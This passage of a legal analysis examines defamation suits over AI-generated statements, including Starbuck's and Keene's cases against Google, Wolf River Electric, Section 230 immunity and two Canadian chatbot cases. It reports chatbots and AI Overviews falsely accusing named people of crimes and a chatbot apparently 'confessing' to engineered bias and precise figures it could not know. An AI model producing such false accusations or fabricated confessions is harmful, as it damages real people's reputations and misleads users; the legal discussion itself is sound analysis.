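Adams also explained why *Walters* did not settle the matter. The Georgia court had a full record, including testimony from an OpenAI expert that Walters did not rebut. The test that Google drew from *Walters* requires the recipient to have believed the statement, but under Delaware law it is enough that a recipient would understand it as defamatory. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) had already distinguished readers who are deceived from users who, like Riehl, know about the errors. Starbuck says that two people asked about the accusations in person and that one of them believed the claim about the Capitol riot.

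The most important difference may be that Starbuck had already complained to Google. He did so publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. The court has not seen the letters, so it does not know whether they identified the same accusations. If they did, and the people responsible at Google ignored them, a general disclaimer would be a weak defense, because warning that some statements may be false does not excuse a company from dealing with a specific statement that someone has reported.

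Starbuck also argues that the AI's own output is evidence of malice, an argument Calvert (2026) discusses in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. That output allegedly included admissions of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike, and of having given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck could not claim that the AI habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on its output to prove malice. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before Google had disclosed any evidence.

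Google's objection is good. A language model can easily produce a precise number or a confession because the conversation leads toward one, and nothing in the opinion shows that the chatbot had access to usage records or information about its designers' intentions. The claim about notice looks much stronger because letters and emails can prove it.

All the statements at issue in the suit date from 2025, after Google merged its earlier chatbot, Bard, into Gemini in February 2024. Claims Journal (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the suit as one about Bard. Starbuck uses the older Bard answers only as evidence that Google knew about the problem. His earlier suit against Meta ended in what The Volokh Conspiracy calls a settlement, without a ruling on these questions.

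### Keene and Wolf River

A case in Illinois is closer to the Munich dispute because it concerns AI Overviews. James Keene, an author whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that overviews in May 2025 described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One overview attributed the life sentence to Wikipedia, but according to the complaint, the article did not mention one. If that is right, the overview resembled those in Munich, where the linked pages did not support the main accusation.

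Here Google did rely on a disclaimer. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), the company told the court in January that ordinary users would not believe overviews conveyed facts, given the disclaimers. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Google cited a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and described overviews as starting points for research.

In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of Keene's case proceed, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. He did not decide how much a disclaimer would matter if users saw it. Keene had to meet a stricter standard than Starbuck because federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not merely possible. As a limited public figure, someone who is a public figure only on certain topics, Keene must also prove actual malice.

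Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. It alleges that the false claim of a life sentence reappeared in June 2026, more than a year after the first complaints to Google, and that an overview in September called him a former drug "kingpin". Google had allegedly apologised in private for an unknown error. None of these allegations has been proven, and Google had not yet responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it. If Keene can prove the dates, they would support the Munich court's concern that a false statement can return after Google has changed the text.

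The case of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is more like that of the Munich publishers. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, alleging that Google's AI showed users false claims that the state attorney general had sued Wolf River. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had cancelled contracts after reading on Google that Wolf River had settled a government lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. According to the complaint, the government had never sued Wolf River.

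Those customers could testify that they read the accusation, believed it and took their business elsewhere, which is the evidence that was missing in *Walters*. To rely on a disclaimer, Google would then have to overcome proof that readers did not treat the overview as a guess. Google could still argue that these customers were unreasonable to believe the accusation, or that the company had not been careless.

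The Wolf River litigation has moved slowly. Google took the case to federal court, but Reason's *Large Libel Models* reports that a federal judge sent a suit fitting its description back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed a deadline. That ruling decided only which court should hear the case and did not address whether a disclaimer protects Google.

### Section 230

An American court might have to decide whether Google is immune from the claim before considering what readers understood. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service must not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a customer posts a false review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the customer but usually not the review site.

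Unlike the EU's host privilege, Section 230 has generally protected services even after a complaint. If it covered AI Overviews, Google could in principle ignore a letter like the one from the Munich publishers without becoming liable for damages.

But Section 230 does not protect a service that creates or develops the information itself, even in part. Courts would therefore face much the same question as in the Munich case, which is who made the statement. Section 230 probably would not cover the claim that Verlagshaus24 had ties to dubious firms, because no other website had provided that information. An overview that accurately summarises a false blog post would be a harder case, because the accusation would come from the blogger and the wording from Google.

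The courts in *Walters* and the Delaware case did not decide whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text. OpenAI won *Walters* on other grounds, and Adams does not mention the law in the Delaware opinion. Baughman, who represents Starbuck, argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that Section 230 does not cover such text. Volokh and Bambauer, who represent neither side, also think it offers no protection.

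In *Bouck*, a dispute outside defamation, claims survived a motion to dismiss on the theory that generative AI tools can make a platform a "creator" of unlawful content, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). The ruling suggests that Google cannot count on Section 230 immunity just because its system starts with other people's pages, though it does not establish that every AI summary falls outside Section 230.

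### Two Canadian cases

In an older Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a grieving passenger they could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The answer linked to a page on the same site that contradicted it. The airline expected the passenger to check that page and refused the discount.

Air Canada argued that the passenger could have found the correct rule on that page. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay compensation.

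The reasoning resembles the Munich court's, except that the tribunal found Air Canada at fault for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had a better argument than Google in one respect, because its link led to the right answer and Google's did not. But Air Canada controlled both pages, whereas Google does not control the websites it links to. The decision does not bind other courts and did not concern anyone's reputation.

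The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac brought a claim in Ontario that is closer to the Munich case. Google's AI summary had falsely identified MacIsaac as a sex offender, according to Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026). MacIsaac alleges that Google "knew, or ought to have known" that overviews could be untrue, Search Engine Journal reports. MacIsaac also argues that Google should be no less liable for software it created and controls than for a human spokesperson.

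A disclaimer can also count against a company, because telling users that its AI makes mistakes is an admission that it knows about them. That admission was not enough in Georgia, where Walters had to show knowledge about a particular output. In Canada, a person suing for defamation generally does not have to prove fault, although a publisher can defend itself by showing that it acted responsibly on a matter of public interest. As in Germany, a disclaimer would therefore help Google mainly if it changed what readers understood. MacIsaac could cite the same disclaimer in seeking punitive damages, as evidence that Google knew the risk.
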